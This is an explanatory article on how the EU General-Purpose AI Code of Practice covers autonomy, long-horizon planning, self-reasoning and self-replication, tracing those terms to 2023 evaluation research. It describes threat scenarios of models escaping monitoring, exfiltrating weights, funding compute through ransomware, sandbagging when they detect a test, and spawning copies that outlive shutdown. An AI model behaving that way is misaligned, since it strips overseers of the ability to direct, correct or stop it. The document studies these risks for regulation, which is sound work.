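# Autonomy, self-reasoning, self-replication and long-horizon planning in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

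## What the Code says about the four capabilities

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of rules for companies that develop AI models. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 as a way for these companies to comply with the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). Its Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to developers of the most advanced models, lists fourteen capabilities that could make a model dangerous on a large scale. The list includes offensive hacking and help with chemical and biological weapons. It also includes four capabilities that came out of AI alignment research, the study of how to keep AI systems doing what people intend: operating autonomously, long-horizon planning, self-reasoning and self-replication.

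### The Act and its most regulated class

The AI Act places duties on providers, the companies that develop an AI system or model and bring it to the EU market. Much of the Act covers AI systems, which are finished products such as a program that screens job applicants, and a separate chapter covers the models inside them. Article 3(63), reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into many downstream products. The large language models behind chatbots are the usual example.

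Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must document it and respect copyright law. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) is presumed to have high-impact capabilities unless its provider can show otherwise.

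Article 3(64) of the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale across the value chain. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to things like public health, security and fundamental rights.

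The standard therefore changes as the field advances. This matters for the four terms because nearly any current language model can plan and act on its own a little, while the Act targets the risks of doing so at the level of the best models in existence. The safety chapter's drafters took this restriction seriously, explaining in a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they wrote for only about 5 to 15 providers. They also warn that the 10²⁵ threshold may soon cover more than the most advanced models, since estimates suggest that hundreds of models will cross it within a few years.

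A model's level of autonomy can be decisive when the European Commission designates a model as one with systemic risk, the Commission notes in its answers to questions about AI agents (programs that take in information from their surroundings and act on it). This designation is based on Annex XIII of the Act. Autonomy is then also among the things the provider has to examine under the Code.

### The Code, its drafters and its signatories

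The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Nine independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake each chaired one of the three working groups, with two vice-chairs. Providers, civil society groups and other experts commented on successive drafts over nine months.

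For providers that sign the Code, the European Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they keep to it, which should give them more predictability. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the benefit as a "presumption of conformity" with the Act. That seems too strong, because the chapter's list of objectives includes the caveat that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of compliance. Following the Code fully puts a signatory in a good position but does not make it immune from enforcement.

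Companies that don't sign the Code must demonstrate compliance by other means. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the Code still informs how the Commission assesses their alternative approaches.

In September 2026 the European Commission's official web page for the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed 21 signatories. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and has to show compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and it is not on the list.

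The 21 signatories are not necessarily all testing their models for self-replication. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signing the safety chapter is optional for a provider that neither has nor plans a model with systemic risk. The public list does not show which companies signed that chapter, except in xAI's case. The drafters' guess of 5 to 15 providers is probably closer to the number that the list of capabilities affects in practice.

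The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers follow a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mostly to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, but the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the core requirements as unchanged.

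### The four entries in Appendix 1.3.1

Appendix 1.3 of the chapter lists systemic risk sources, which are factors that might give rise to systemic risk, alone or in combination. It groups them into capabilities, propensities, and a third category that covers affordances and other features of a model's setting. A capability is something a model can do, a propensity is something it tends to do, and an affordance is something its configuration and surroundings let it do. For a model running on a company's servers, the ability to work out how to copy its own files to another machine would be a capability, and a tendency to try this without being told to would be a propensity. A network connection and a working password would be affordances.

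The four terms stand in the list of capabilities, Appendix 1.3.1, where Samwald and colleagues word them as follows:

- Point (5): "capabilities to operate autonomously".
- Point (7): "capabilities of long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising".
- Point (8): "capabilities of self-reasoning". Two examples follow in brackets: "a model's ability to reason about itself, its implementation, or environment", and "its ability to know if it is being evaluated".
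- Point (10): "capabilities to self-replicate, self-improve, or modify its own implementation environment".

The Code contains no further text on the four capabilities. The surrounding entries are just as short, and several cover related capabilities: learning new tasks adaptively (6), evading human oversight (9), and automating AI research and development (11). The entries can overlap. For example, a model that rewrites the monitoring software on its own server has shown some capability under points (9) and (10), and also under point (5) if nobody was directing it.

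Two of the four entries also combine different capabilities. Point (7) lists forecasting with planning, although a model can predict election results very well without planning, and the wording leaves unclear whether "long-horizon" applies to all three nouns or only to the first. Point (10) covers a similarly wide range of behaviour. Alignment researchers worry about a model copying itself to a rented server and running there, but a coding assistant that installs a missing software library on the machine where it runs, as coding assistants routinely do, has arguably modified its own implementation environment.

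The Code also doesn't set a level for any of the four capabilities. It doesn't specify how long a horizon must be to count as long, or how many unsupervised steps make an operation autonomous. Article 3(65) helps somewhat, because it requires a systemic risk to be specific to capabilities at the frontier. This rules out reading point (7) as covering every model that can plan something as simple as a shopping list. But it only ranks a model against the most advanced ones, and a provider needs to know more than its model's rank to decide what to test for.

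Autonomy appears in two of the three lists. Besides point (5), the list of affordances includes the "level of human oversight", with "degree of model autonomy" as the example. The two entries differ, since a model able to work alone for a day may have to stop for its operator's approval every five minutes, and a weak model may run unsupervised. In its answer on AI agents, the Commission cites both entries and point (7) without explaining how they relate, and describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

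A signatory cannot drop any of the entries, however loose they are. The appendix introduces its fourteen points with the word "include", and under the chapter's glossary, "including" and its grammatical variations introduce a minimum list, to which further items may belong. But the appendix describes everything in it as only a *potential* source of systemic risk. A model is therefore not found dangerous just because it plans well over long periods, though its provider must take that capability into account when looking for systemic risks.

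### What the glossary defines

Most of the glossary's 35 entries are about procedure ("near miss", "management body", "systemic risk tiers"), but two come from the same research vocabulary as the four terms. "Deception" means model behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others", including deliberate underperformance by a model that detects an evaluation. "(Self-)exfiltration of model weights" means access to or transfer of a model's weights (the numbers produced by training) from secure storage by the model itself or an unauthorised actor.

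There is no entry for operating autonomously, long-horizon planning, self-reasoning or self-replication. Nor is there one for "capability".

The two definitions help clarify related terms that are left undefined. Knowing that a test is under way falls under self-reasoning, and if the model then does badly on purpose, that is deception. A model can do the first without the second, so finding no deception is not enough for a provider to have dealt with point (8). Exfiltration is at most one stage of self-replication, because weights that have left secure storage are only a file until someone, or the model itself, runs them somewhere.

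The chapter gives no reason for defining deception and self-exfiltration but not the others. One plausible guess is that signatories need to know what these two terms mean to meet obligations elsewhere in the chapter. Appendix 3.2 requires them to minimise the risk of deception during model evaluations, and Appendix 4.4 requires them to guard against self-exfiltration by running models inside sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments.

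The Code gives no definition of long-horizon planning as exact as its definition of "non-state external threats", the attackers against whom a signatory must secure its model. That definition specifies a team comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, working for several months on a budget of up to EUR 1 million. Those numbers are debatable, but a security department can plan around them.

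The chapter gives a rule of interpretation instead of definitions. Under Recital (i), signatories who are in doubt should read Appendix 1 in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. The chapter is also to be read in line with any guidance from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. Under this rule, the coding assistant and its missing library are easy to set aside because the harm is trivial. The rule is harder to apply to a model that can copy itself to a new server in a laboratory test but cannot pay for the server. Judging how severe and probable the harm is depends on what one thinks self-replication is, which is the very point in doubt.

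The drafters did not expect the July 2025 text to be sufficient on its own. In their statement, they called for regular reviews, for example every two years, and for continuing guidance from the AI Office on how to comply as the technology develops. The AI Office also chairs a Signatory Taskforce, which is meant to make application of the Code coherent. Any of these could supply definitions without an amendment to the AI Act.

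### Loss of control in Appendix 1.4

Appendix 1.4 names four "specified" systemic risks, which every signatory must treat as present for the purpose of analysis, whatever other risks it identifies. They are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code again uses alignment vocabulary when it defines loss of control as risks "from humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model."

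A second sentence lists possible sources of such risks: misalignment with human intent or values, deception, power-seeking behaviour, resistance to goal modification, self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, and "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems".

The Code's description of loss of control names self-reasoning and self-replication. It omits long-horizon planning and mentions autonomy only through an adverb describing the creation or improvement of AI. These omissions are strange, because a model that escapes human direction for any length of time would presumably have to act on its own and plan ahead, whether or not it ever built another model. Both capabilities are still potential sources of any systemic risk under Appendix 1.3.1, but the Code leaves it to providers to connect them to loss of control.

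The other three specified risks each describe a change for the worse and its degree, such as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers or "significantly enhancing capabilities" for persuasion. "Significantly" is vague, but it implies that an evaluator should compare the situation with the model to the situation without it. The entry on loss of control gives an outcome and a list of origins, but no degree. The list also mixes propensities, such as power-seeking, with self-replication, which could mean either the ability to copy oneself, as in point (10), or the act of doing so. It is therefore unclear whether the entry covers a model that can copy itself but never has.

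A signatory must still use these terms when it identifies and analyses systemic risks, and then account for the result to the AI Office. This raises the question of whether terms listed this way can support a legal duty.

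## How the terms passed from alignment research into EU law

The four terms reached the Code by different routes, which partly explains why they fit together loosely. Long-horizon planning appears under that name in a list of dangerous capabilities that AI researchers published in 2023. Autonomy and self-replication were already in the AI Act when work on the Code began. Self-reasoning came last, in the second draft of December 2024, where it replaced "situational awareness". The changes in wording are easy to trace from one document to the next, but the drafters explained only a few of them.

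### The research of 2023

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued that AI developers should test their models for capabilities that could lead to extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes. They distinguished tests of what a model can do from tests of whether it is inclined to use its capabilities harmfully. The Code makes the same division by listing capabilities and propensities separately.

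"Model evaluation for extreme risks" lists nine dangerous capabilities, each with a short description. A model capable of "long-horizon planning" can make plans unfolding over long periods, "or at least involving many interdependent steps". It can plan in many domains and adapt to obstacles and adversaries. It can also plan in unfamiliar settings without much trial and error, so a program that masters one game over a million practice rounds would probably not qualify.

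A model with "situational awareness" can tell whether it is in training, evaluation or deployment, which allows it to behave differently in each. It can also recognize that it is a model and has some knowledge of its surroundings, such as which company trained it, where the servers are and who has administrative access.

The entry on "self-proliferation" describes a model that breaks out of its local environment, perhaps through a software vulnerability or by corrupting an engineer, and exploits weaknesses in the systems that monitor it. The model earns money through online piecework or ransomware, buys cloud computing with it and runs "a large number of other AI systems". It may also find ways to smuggle out its own code and weights.

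Autonomy has no entry of its own in this table, although a model would need it to earn its own money. Forecasting appears under "political strategy", where the example is a high score in forecasting competitions on world affairs. The descriptions are looser than definitions, since their column is headed "Could include". An evaluator can use them to decide what to look for, but they set no threshold for passing.

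ARC Evals, a model-testing group that later became METR, produced something closer to a definition. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, described a capability they called "autonomous replication and adaptation". An AI system has it to the extent that it can do all of the following without human help:

- earn an income, whether by honest freelancing or by crime;
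- turn that income, or anything else it has, into extra computing power;
- set up its weights and supporting software on other machines, and improve itself;
- notice that a strategy is failing and try a different one.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left stealing the weights off the list. They wanted a threshold that would still be informative after someone had leaked or stolen a model, since the model might then have access to its own weights and a criminal could train it further. Shevlane and colleagues had included escape and exfiltration in their description, so the two research texts of 2023 already differed on whether escape is part of the capability.

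To test for it, Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. A simple program let each agent run commands on a virtual machine and see the results. The twelve tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to obtaining a student's university login by phishing (the student had consented) and retraining a small open model to handle longer texts. A person then classed each attempt as complete, partially complete or not complete.

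Overseers also overrode refusals by replacing a model's statement that it could not complete a task with one in which it agreed to make a plan. They did this because they were measuring ability, now called capability, and not willingness, now called propensity.

The agents solved only the easiest tasks. In the phishing test, a GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions and drafted a personalised email, but it had researched a different person with the same name. Kinniment and colleagues had chosen tasks they thought were easier than real-world replication, and concluded from the failures that these agents were "far from capable" of it. They did not say the same of the next generation of models. GPT-4 and the first versions of Claude are now more than three years old, and researchers have since run replication tests on far stronger models.

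### The G7 code and the AI Act

In October 2023 the G7 governments issued the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct, a voluntary set of actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its list of risks to examine includes models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'" and models training other models. The quotation marks around "self-replicating" are in the original, perhaps because the term was still unfamiliar in official language.

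Recital 110 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, contains almost the same phrase. Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and guide its interpretation, but they create no duties by themselves. This one attributes its list of risks to "international approaches" without naming any. Because the wording is so similar, the phrase probably came from the Hiroshima code, or from a source common to both texts.

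Neither document defines self-replication, and the phrase they share requires much less than the research descriptions do. A model can make copies of itself without earning money, finding computing power or recovering from failure. Taken literally, the phrase would cover a model that runs a single command to duplicate its weights file.

Autonomy is the only one of the four terms with a counterpart in the Act's binding provisions on models. One of the designation criteria in Annex XIII concerns evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its adaptability to new tasks and its "level of autonomy and scalability". The Annex doesn't provide the scale that the word "level" implies.

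Long-horizon planning and self-reasoning appear in none of these official texts. Nor does situational awareness.

### Three drafts and a final text

The AI Office published the first draft of the Code on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The draft had six entries under the heading "Dangerous model capabilities", including all four terms or their forerunners.

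| Term in the final Code | Research of 2023 | G7 code and AI Act | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating autonomously | No separate entry | "level of autonomy and scalability" | "Autonomy, scalability, adaptability to learn new tasks" | Same wording | "capabilities to operate autonomously" |
| Long-horizon planning | Shevlane and colleagues: "Long-horizon planning" | No counterpart | "Long-horizon planning, forecasting, and strategising" | Same wording | "capabilities of long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" |
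| Self-reasoning | Shevlane and colleagues: "Situational awareness" | No counterpart | "Situational awareness" | "Self-reasoning", explained as reasoning about and modifying the environment | "capabilities of self-reasoning", with knowing about evaluation as an example |
| Self-replication | Shevlane and colleagues: "Self-proliferation"; Kinniment and colleagues: "autonomous replication and adaptation" | "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'" | "Self-replication, self-improvement, and ability to train other models" | "Self-replication, self-improvement, and ability to train and develop itself or other models" | "capabilities to self-replicate, self-improve, or modify its own implementation environment" |

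Two of the November entries resemble the Act's language. The entry on autonomy combines autonomy, scalability and adaptability to new tasks, as Annex XIII does. The entry on self-replication puts copying next to the training of other models, as the G7 code and Recital 110 do. The closest match for long-horizon planning and situational awareness is the table by Shevlane and colleagues, which lists both under those exact names.

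In December, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024) removed the word "dangerous" from the heading in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. According to their note on the changes, they clarified that capabilities "are not risks in themselves" but belong in the analysis of risk. They also made the list more binding. In the November draft, signatories "consider" the listed sources particularly relevant, while in the December draft they "commit to considering" each capability when they analyse a systemic risk.

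The new heading at least partly met a criticism from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models. In *EU AI Act* (2024), a summary of its comments on the first draft, the company objected that the risk list relied on "dangerous" capabilities, whereas the Act uses the term "high-impact". The drafters didn't say whose comments had persuaded them.

The drafters gave no reason for replacing situational awareness with self-reasoning, though the terms mean different things. The December entry described self-reasoning as an ability to "reason about and modify the environment", including the model's own implementation, while Shevlane and colleagues described situational awareness as a kind of knowledge. A model might recognise a test from the style of the questions but be unable to edit its own code, and a model that is good at programming could edit the code that runs it without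 recognising a test. Google DeepMind had used the term "self-reasoning" for a group of tests earlier in 2024. The drafters may have taken it from there, but their note doesn't mention those tests.

By July 2025 the entry on self-reasoning had changed again. Modifying the implementation environment had moved to the entry on self-replication, and self-reasoning had gained a new example, the ability to know whether an evaluation is under way. This restored part of the older meaning, because Shevlane and colleagues had listed a very similar ability first under situational awareness.

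The phrase about modification began in a different entry, which helps to explain why point (10) arguably covers even the coding assistant and its missing library. The drafters seem to have moved the phrase to tidy the text. The public drafts contain no argument that changing one's software environment and replicating are the same kind of capability.

The other two terms changed less. Long-horizon planning was listed with forecasting and strategising throughout, and the drafters changed only an "and" to an "or". This matters somewhat because a provider could have read the earlier wording as requiring all three together. Autonomy was no longer listed with scalability, and learning new tasks became a separate point. In December, the drafters had also added a second mention of autonomy to the list of affordances, where the entry on human oversight gained "degree of autonomy of the model" as an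 example.

The description of loss of control changed in a similar way. In November it was a single line about the inability to control "powerful autonomous" models. In December the drafters renamed the risk "loss of human oversight" and gave three examples: evading oversight, a tendency to deceive, and automated AI research. The final text restored the original name and added self-reasoning and self-replication, which neither of the first two versions had mentioned. It no longer described the models themselves as "autonomous", as both drafts had.

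The third draft came in the middle of this last set of changes. CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives its release date as 11 March 2025. In their opening statement to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs and vice-chairs described their work as streamlining, clarifying and simplifying, but gave no reason specific to any of the four terms.

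Outside comments may have prompted some of the changes, but the public record offers little evidence of this. The AI Office received 354 responses on the first draft and 336 on the second. Its survey form for the first draft, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, had a single set of questions covering all the sources of systemic risk, with 500 characters to explain a rating and another 500 for suggestions. Respondents could attach longer documents, and the AI Office promised to keep the responses confidential, so any request to include "self-reasoning" may be in a file the public cannot read.

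### Shared authors and shared words

Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the paper with Shevlane, also helped to draft the Code. Bengio also led the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that experts wrote for governments.

To select systemic risks, the drafters considered whether major international documents sufficiently recognised each risk. The second draft gives four examples of such documents: the Hiroshima code, the interim edition of the report Bengio led, and one each from the United Nations and the OECD. Bengio, one of the drafters, had therefore overseen a document that the group used to select risks, though the group named it openly. The drafters used these documents to select the main risks, such as cyber offence, but didn't say they had used them to choose the capabilities.

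The documents don't establish that Bengio and Anderljung carried their vocabulary from the 2023 paper into the Code. The AI Office assigned the taxonomy of systemic risks to Working Group 2, which Matthias Samwald chaired. Bengio chaired Working Group 3, on technical mitigation, and Anderljung was a vice-chair of Working Group 4, on governance. The chairs presented each draft jointly, so either of them could still have suggested a term. But "long-horizon planning" was already in wider use by late 2024, and a drafter could have picked it up without reading the paper.

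Hugging Face suspected instead that the first draft's list of main risks reflected what the biggest companies were prepared to discuss, at the expense of likelier harms, such as failures of hastily deployed AI in critical services. Several large developers had already published safety frameworks on the same topics, and Hugging Face thought it reasonable to assume that they would be more willing to accept categories they already used. Hugging Face was inferring motives and cited no drafter in support. Its argument was about the list of main risks, so it extends to the four capabilities only by analogy.

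The two explanations are hard to separate because employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic helped write the 2023 paper. A term could have entered the Code directly from the paper, through a company's framework, or both.

The evidence that a term came from earlier documents is strongest for autonomy and self-replication. For autonomy, the Act lists three qualities that appear together again in the Code written to implement it. For self-replication, the G7 code, the recital and the first draft all make the same unusual pairing with the training of other models. For long-horizon planning, the matching name and two shared authors make a link to the 2023 paper plausible but don't prove it. The evidence is weakest for self-reasoning, because its meaning changed twice in eight months without a published explanation.

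### From descriptions to labels

The Code describes each term in less detail than the research did. Shevlane and colleagues describe long-horizon planning in enough detail for an evaluator to start designing a test, which would give the model a task with many dependent steps, put an obstacle in the way, and use a setting the model is unlikely to have encountered in training. Point (7) of the Code only names the capability alongside two related ones.

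The loss is larger for self-replication. A model that can copy itself to a new server but cannot pay for the server does not meet Kinniment and colleagues' definition, which requires all four abilities, but it does fit the phrase in the G7 code and Recital 110. Under point (10), a provider and the AI Office could each defend either view of whether the model can self-replicate.

Neither paper gave the drafters a usable legal definition. Shevlane and colleagues offered only illustrations, and Kinniment and colleagues warned that their results set no upper limit on the risk from a model, because better software or further training could produce a more capable agent. Their twelve tasks would also have made a bad statutory test, because some were trivial even in 2023 and the AI Office would learn very little about a model released in 2026 from a list fixed at that time.

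The drafters had this problem in mind. Their stated principles included making the Code "future-proof", with room for rapid updates as the technology changed, and making measures specific enough for providers to understand how to meet them. In the second draft they still expected to add more detail, especially in "key performance indicators" to track whether a signatory had met its commitments. The third draft replaced the indicators with stricter reporting commitments. The indicators in the second draft were mostly about documents and procedures, so they might never have included a test for planning or replication, but dropping them removed one place where such a test could have gone.

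The Code could have kept the threat scenarios more easily than the tests, because the scenarios go out of date more slowly. A model that earns money, rents servers and keeps itself running after its operators try to stop it is as recognisable a danger now as it was in 2023, whichever tasks evaluators use to test for it. Shevlane and colleagues also proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its combined capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. The Code's list of capabilities has no equivalent rule, and signatories have to connect each listed capability to a possible harm through the general procedure for assessing systemic risk.

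## What a listed capability obliges a provider to do

The Code requires signatories to follow a procedure for identifying, analysing and accepting systemic risks, but it does not require them to define the four terms. During that procedure, a signatory will have to decide what at least one capability means in practice. It can largely choose which capability to define and how, within limits set mostly by the rules on testing quality.

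In a hypothetical case, a company has trained a model for software work. A customer gives it a task in the morning, such as moving a payment service to a new database. The model works on it for about eight hours in a cloud environment where it can run commands, install software and use the internet. Nobody looks at the work until the evening. The model is in the Act's most regulated class, and the company has signed the Code's safety chapter.

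The company must write two documents. Its Framework describes how it handles systemic risk in general, and the company must approve it at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Its Model Report applies that procedure to this particular model. METR (2025) has published an example Framework for a hypothetical developer, drawn mainly from the Code, but warns that the example may not fully adhere to the Code.

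| Step | What the signatory does | Must it define a listed capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Identification (Measure 2.1) | Searches for systemic risks and adds the four specified ones | No |
| Scenarios (2.2) | Describes how each risk might come about | No, but it may |
| Outside information (3.1) | Gathers research, forecasts and incident data | No |
| Evaluation (3.2) | Tests the model | In effect yes, for each capability it tests |
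| Modelling and estimation (3.3, 3.4) | Traces paths to harm and estimates probability and severity | No, but it may |
| Monitoring after release (3.5) | Watches how the model behaves in use | No |
| Acceptance criteria (4.1) | Sets levels of risk in terms of capabilities | Yes for loss of control, though it chooses the capability |
| Decision (4.2) | Proceeds, or holds back and reduces the risk | No |
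| Model Report (Commitment 7) | Gives the AI Office its results and reasons | No, but it must disclose the tests it used |

### Two routes into the assessment

A capability can enter the assessment through an open search for risks, or because loss of control is on the list of risks every signatory must assess.

For the open search, Samwald and colleagues set out five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The signatory lists the risks of these types that its model could pose. It then analyses their "relevant characteristics", such as their nature and their sources, which may include any of the fourteen capabilities.

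*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the search for risks as starting from the model's capabilities, but the text of Measure 2.1 starts from harms. A provider has to ask first what could go wrong, and then whether a capability such as long-horizon planning would contribute.

The company might list damage to critical infrastructure as a risk, since utilities could use the agent to maintain their software and the agent could introduce the same fault everywhere. Autonomous operation is an obvious source of this risk, because nobody checks the agent's work for eight hours. The company then has to decide whether the risk meets the Act's definition of a systemic risk. If it reasonably concludes that the risk doesn't, the open search creates no duty to test the model for autonomy.

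A signatory has less discretion over loss of control, which it must analyse even if it finds the idea far-fetched. Strictly, under the Code, loss of control "may emerge from" self-reasoning, self-replication and the other listed sources, so a signatory could analyse the risk without a separate section on each. But leaving out self-replication would be hard to defend for an agent that routinely installs software on servers, because it would need many of the same skills to set up a copy of itself.

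For most frontier models, the duty to examine self-replication and self-reasoning probably comes much more from loss of control than from the list of fourteen capabilities. The duty to examine long-horizon planning depends more on the list, because the description of loss of control omits it.

### Must every provider consider all fourteen?

The list in Appendix 1.3 is a minimum rather than a set of suggestions, despite the words "non-exhaustive" and "potential". The appendix uses "include", which, according to the glossary, introduces "the minimum required by the term referred to".

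On a strict reading, a signatory has to consider all fourteen capabilities for every model. Gil Gasiola (2025), in *The GPAI Code of Practice*, seems to take this view, since he describes Appendix 1 as outlining the types, nature and sources of risk that providers "must assess". He doesn't argue for it, but the Code's text offers some support. The glossary uses "non-exhaustive" and "minimum" in the same definition, and the two are compatible because a list can allow additions but not deletions. The word "potential" also fits this reading, because the signatory is supposed to find out whether a capability is a source of risk in a particular model.

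The text can also be read more loosely, so that the signatory considers only the capabilities that seem relevant. The "term referred to" in the glossary's definition is "model capabilities". On this view, the glossary defines what counts as a capability, and any obligation to act on it has to come from Measure 2.1. That Measure covers only "relevant" characteristics of risks, and it introduces sources with "such as", which the glossary doesn't define. The drafting history slightly supports this reading, because signatories committed to considering each capability in the second draft but not in the final text.

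Both readings look worse when pushed. Point (14) of the list is the ability to control physical systems, and on the strict reading the company has to think about robots and industrial machinery for a model that writes software. This is a small burden, though. Recital (c) makes the depth of scrutiny and documentation proportionate to the risk, so a sentence or two might be enough. (It might not even be wasted effort, if some customers write software for factories.)

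A more serious problem with the looser reading is that the company can't know a capability is irrelevant without giving it at least some thought. If it leaves out self-replication because it sells a coding tool and no customer has asked for one that copies itself, it has already considered the capability. A reading that allowed the company to skip even that would conflict with Recital (i), under which signatories interpret the chapter according to its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

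The strict reading is better, as long as "consider" is taken literally. A signatory has to think about all fourteen capabilities, but it doesn't have to test for or define them all. The remaining dispute is mostly about who has to justify a gap. On the strict reading, omitting a capability is a fault in itself, while on the looser one the AI Office would first have to show that the capability was relevant. A signatory can avoid this dispute by writing a line about each capability.

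Christoph Winter, who edits a legal commentary on these rules, warns in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the Act's key provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". This is at least as true of the Code.

### From a scenario to a test

After identifying a risk, the signatory develops scenarios in which the risk might become real. Measure 2.2 requires only that their number and level of detail be "appropriate". For loss of control, the signatory might imagine that a customer tells an agent to keep a service running whatever happens. The agent then uses the customer's account to start more agents like itself, which keep running after the customer switches off the original.

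This scenario largely determines which definition of self-replication to use, though it doesn't state one. The extra agents run on the company's own servers, so the original never needs access to its weights. The company would learn very little about this danger by testing whether the model can steal its weights, and a different scenario would call for a different test.

Under Measure 3.1, the company also gathers information that doesn't depend on its own model, for example from research literature, incident databases, forecasts and expert interviews. It must use this information when designing its tests. A company that invents its own measure of self-replication without looking at the published ones would therefore need to explain why.

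Measure 3.2 then requires evaluations of the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Read literally, the "and/or" would let the company test whether its agent tends to start copies of itself without testing whether it could. But for any capability it does test, the company needs an operational definition, because it has to choose tasks and decide what counts as success. It must also include open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour, which gives some protection against a definition that is too narrow.

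The next steps require less precision. Risk modelling (3.3) builds on the scenarios to trace the pathways from the model to the harm. Risk estimation (3.4) assigns the harm a probability and a severity. A qualitative score such as "moderate" is acceptable, even if the provider has measured precisely how often its agent completes a replication task.

After release, the company monitors the model under Measure 3.5. It must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safety measures. These evaluators can use their own definitions instead of the company's. If one of them tests the coding agent for self-replication by a stricter standard and publishes the result, the company may not retaliate, provided the evaluator has followed certain rules of conduct. The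 company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. This form of access is not required for models that qualify as similarly safe to an earlier one.

### Where a measurable definition becomes compulsory

Measure 4.1 comes closest to requiring signatories to define capabilities. A signatory must describe in its Framework how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, using "systemic risk tiers" that each correspond to a level of risk. The tiers must be measurable, be defined in terms of model capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. A signatory may use other criteria for a risk that doesn't suit tiers, but not for the four specified risks, which include loss of control.

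The company must also estimate in its Framework when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. Vague tiers make this hard, because nobody can sensibly forecast when a model will reach "advanced autonomy" without knowing what would count as reaching it.

Yet the Code leaves the choice of capability to the signatory. The coding company might set three tiers for loss of control:

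- The model completes software tasks that take a skilled person an hour.
- It completes tasks that take a working day.
- It completes tasks that take a week, and can also set itself up again on a new server after an operator has shut it down.

The company's agent has reached the day-long tier but not the week-long one, so the formal conditions are met once the company specifies a success rate. Self-replication appears in the highest tier only because the company chose to include it. Another signatory could base its tiers entirely on automated AI research and never produce a measurable definition of self-replication, self-reasoning or planning.

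A signatory could also set a single measurable tier so high that no model will reach it for years, which would make it useless as a warning. The main obstacle is another part of Measure 4.1, which requires the signatory to justify how its tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable. The signatory must also leave a safety margin for later improvements in the model, tests that understate its abilities, and safeguards that fail. If the coding agent completes 45 per cent of the week-long tasks and the company has set the tier at 50 per cent, the company will have trouble arguing that the margin is wide enough.

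CSET considers it critical that providers set their tiers in advance, so that they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. Setting tiers in advance only partly prevents this, because Measure 1.3 lets a signatory update its Framework as long as it records how and why. The AI Office must get access to the new version within five business days, so it could see if the company moved its 50 per cent line.

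Under Measure 4.2, a provider that finds the risk unacceptable, or can foresee that it soon will be, has to take action before it proceeds with development, release or use. It might restrict access, withhold the model or add safeguards, and then it assesses the model again. No listed capability blocks a release by itself. A model that can replicate itself may go on the market if the provider can show that the remaining risk is acceptable under criteria that it wrote itself.

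### What the Model Report has to disclose

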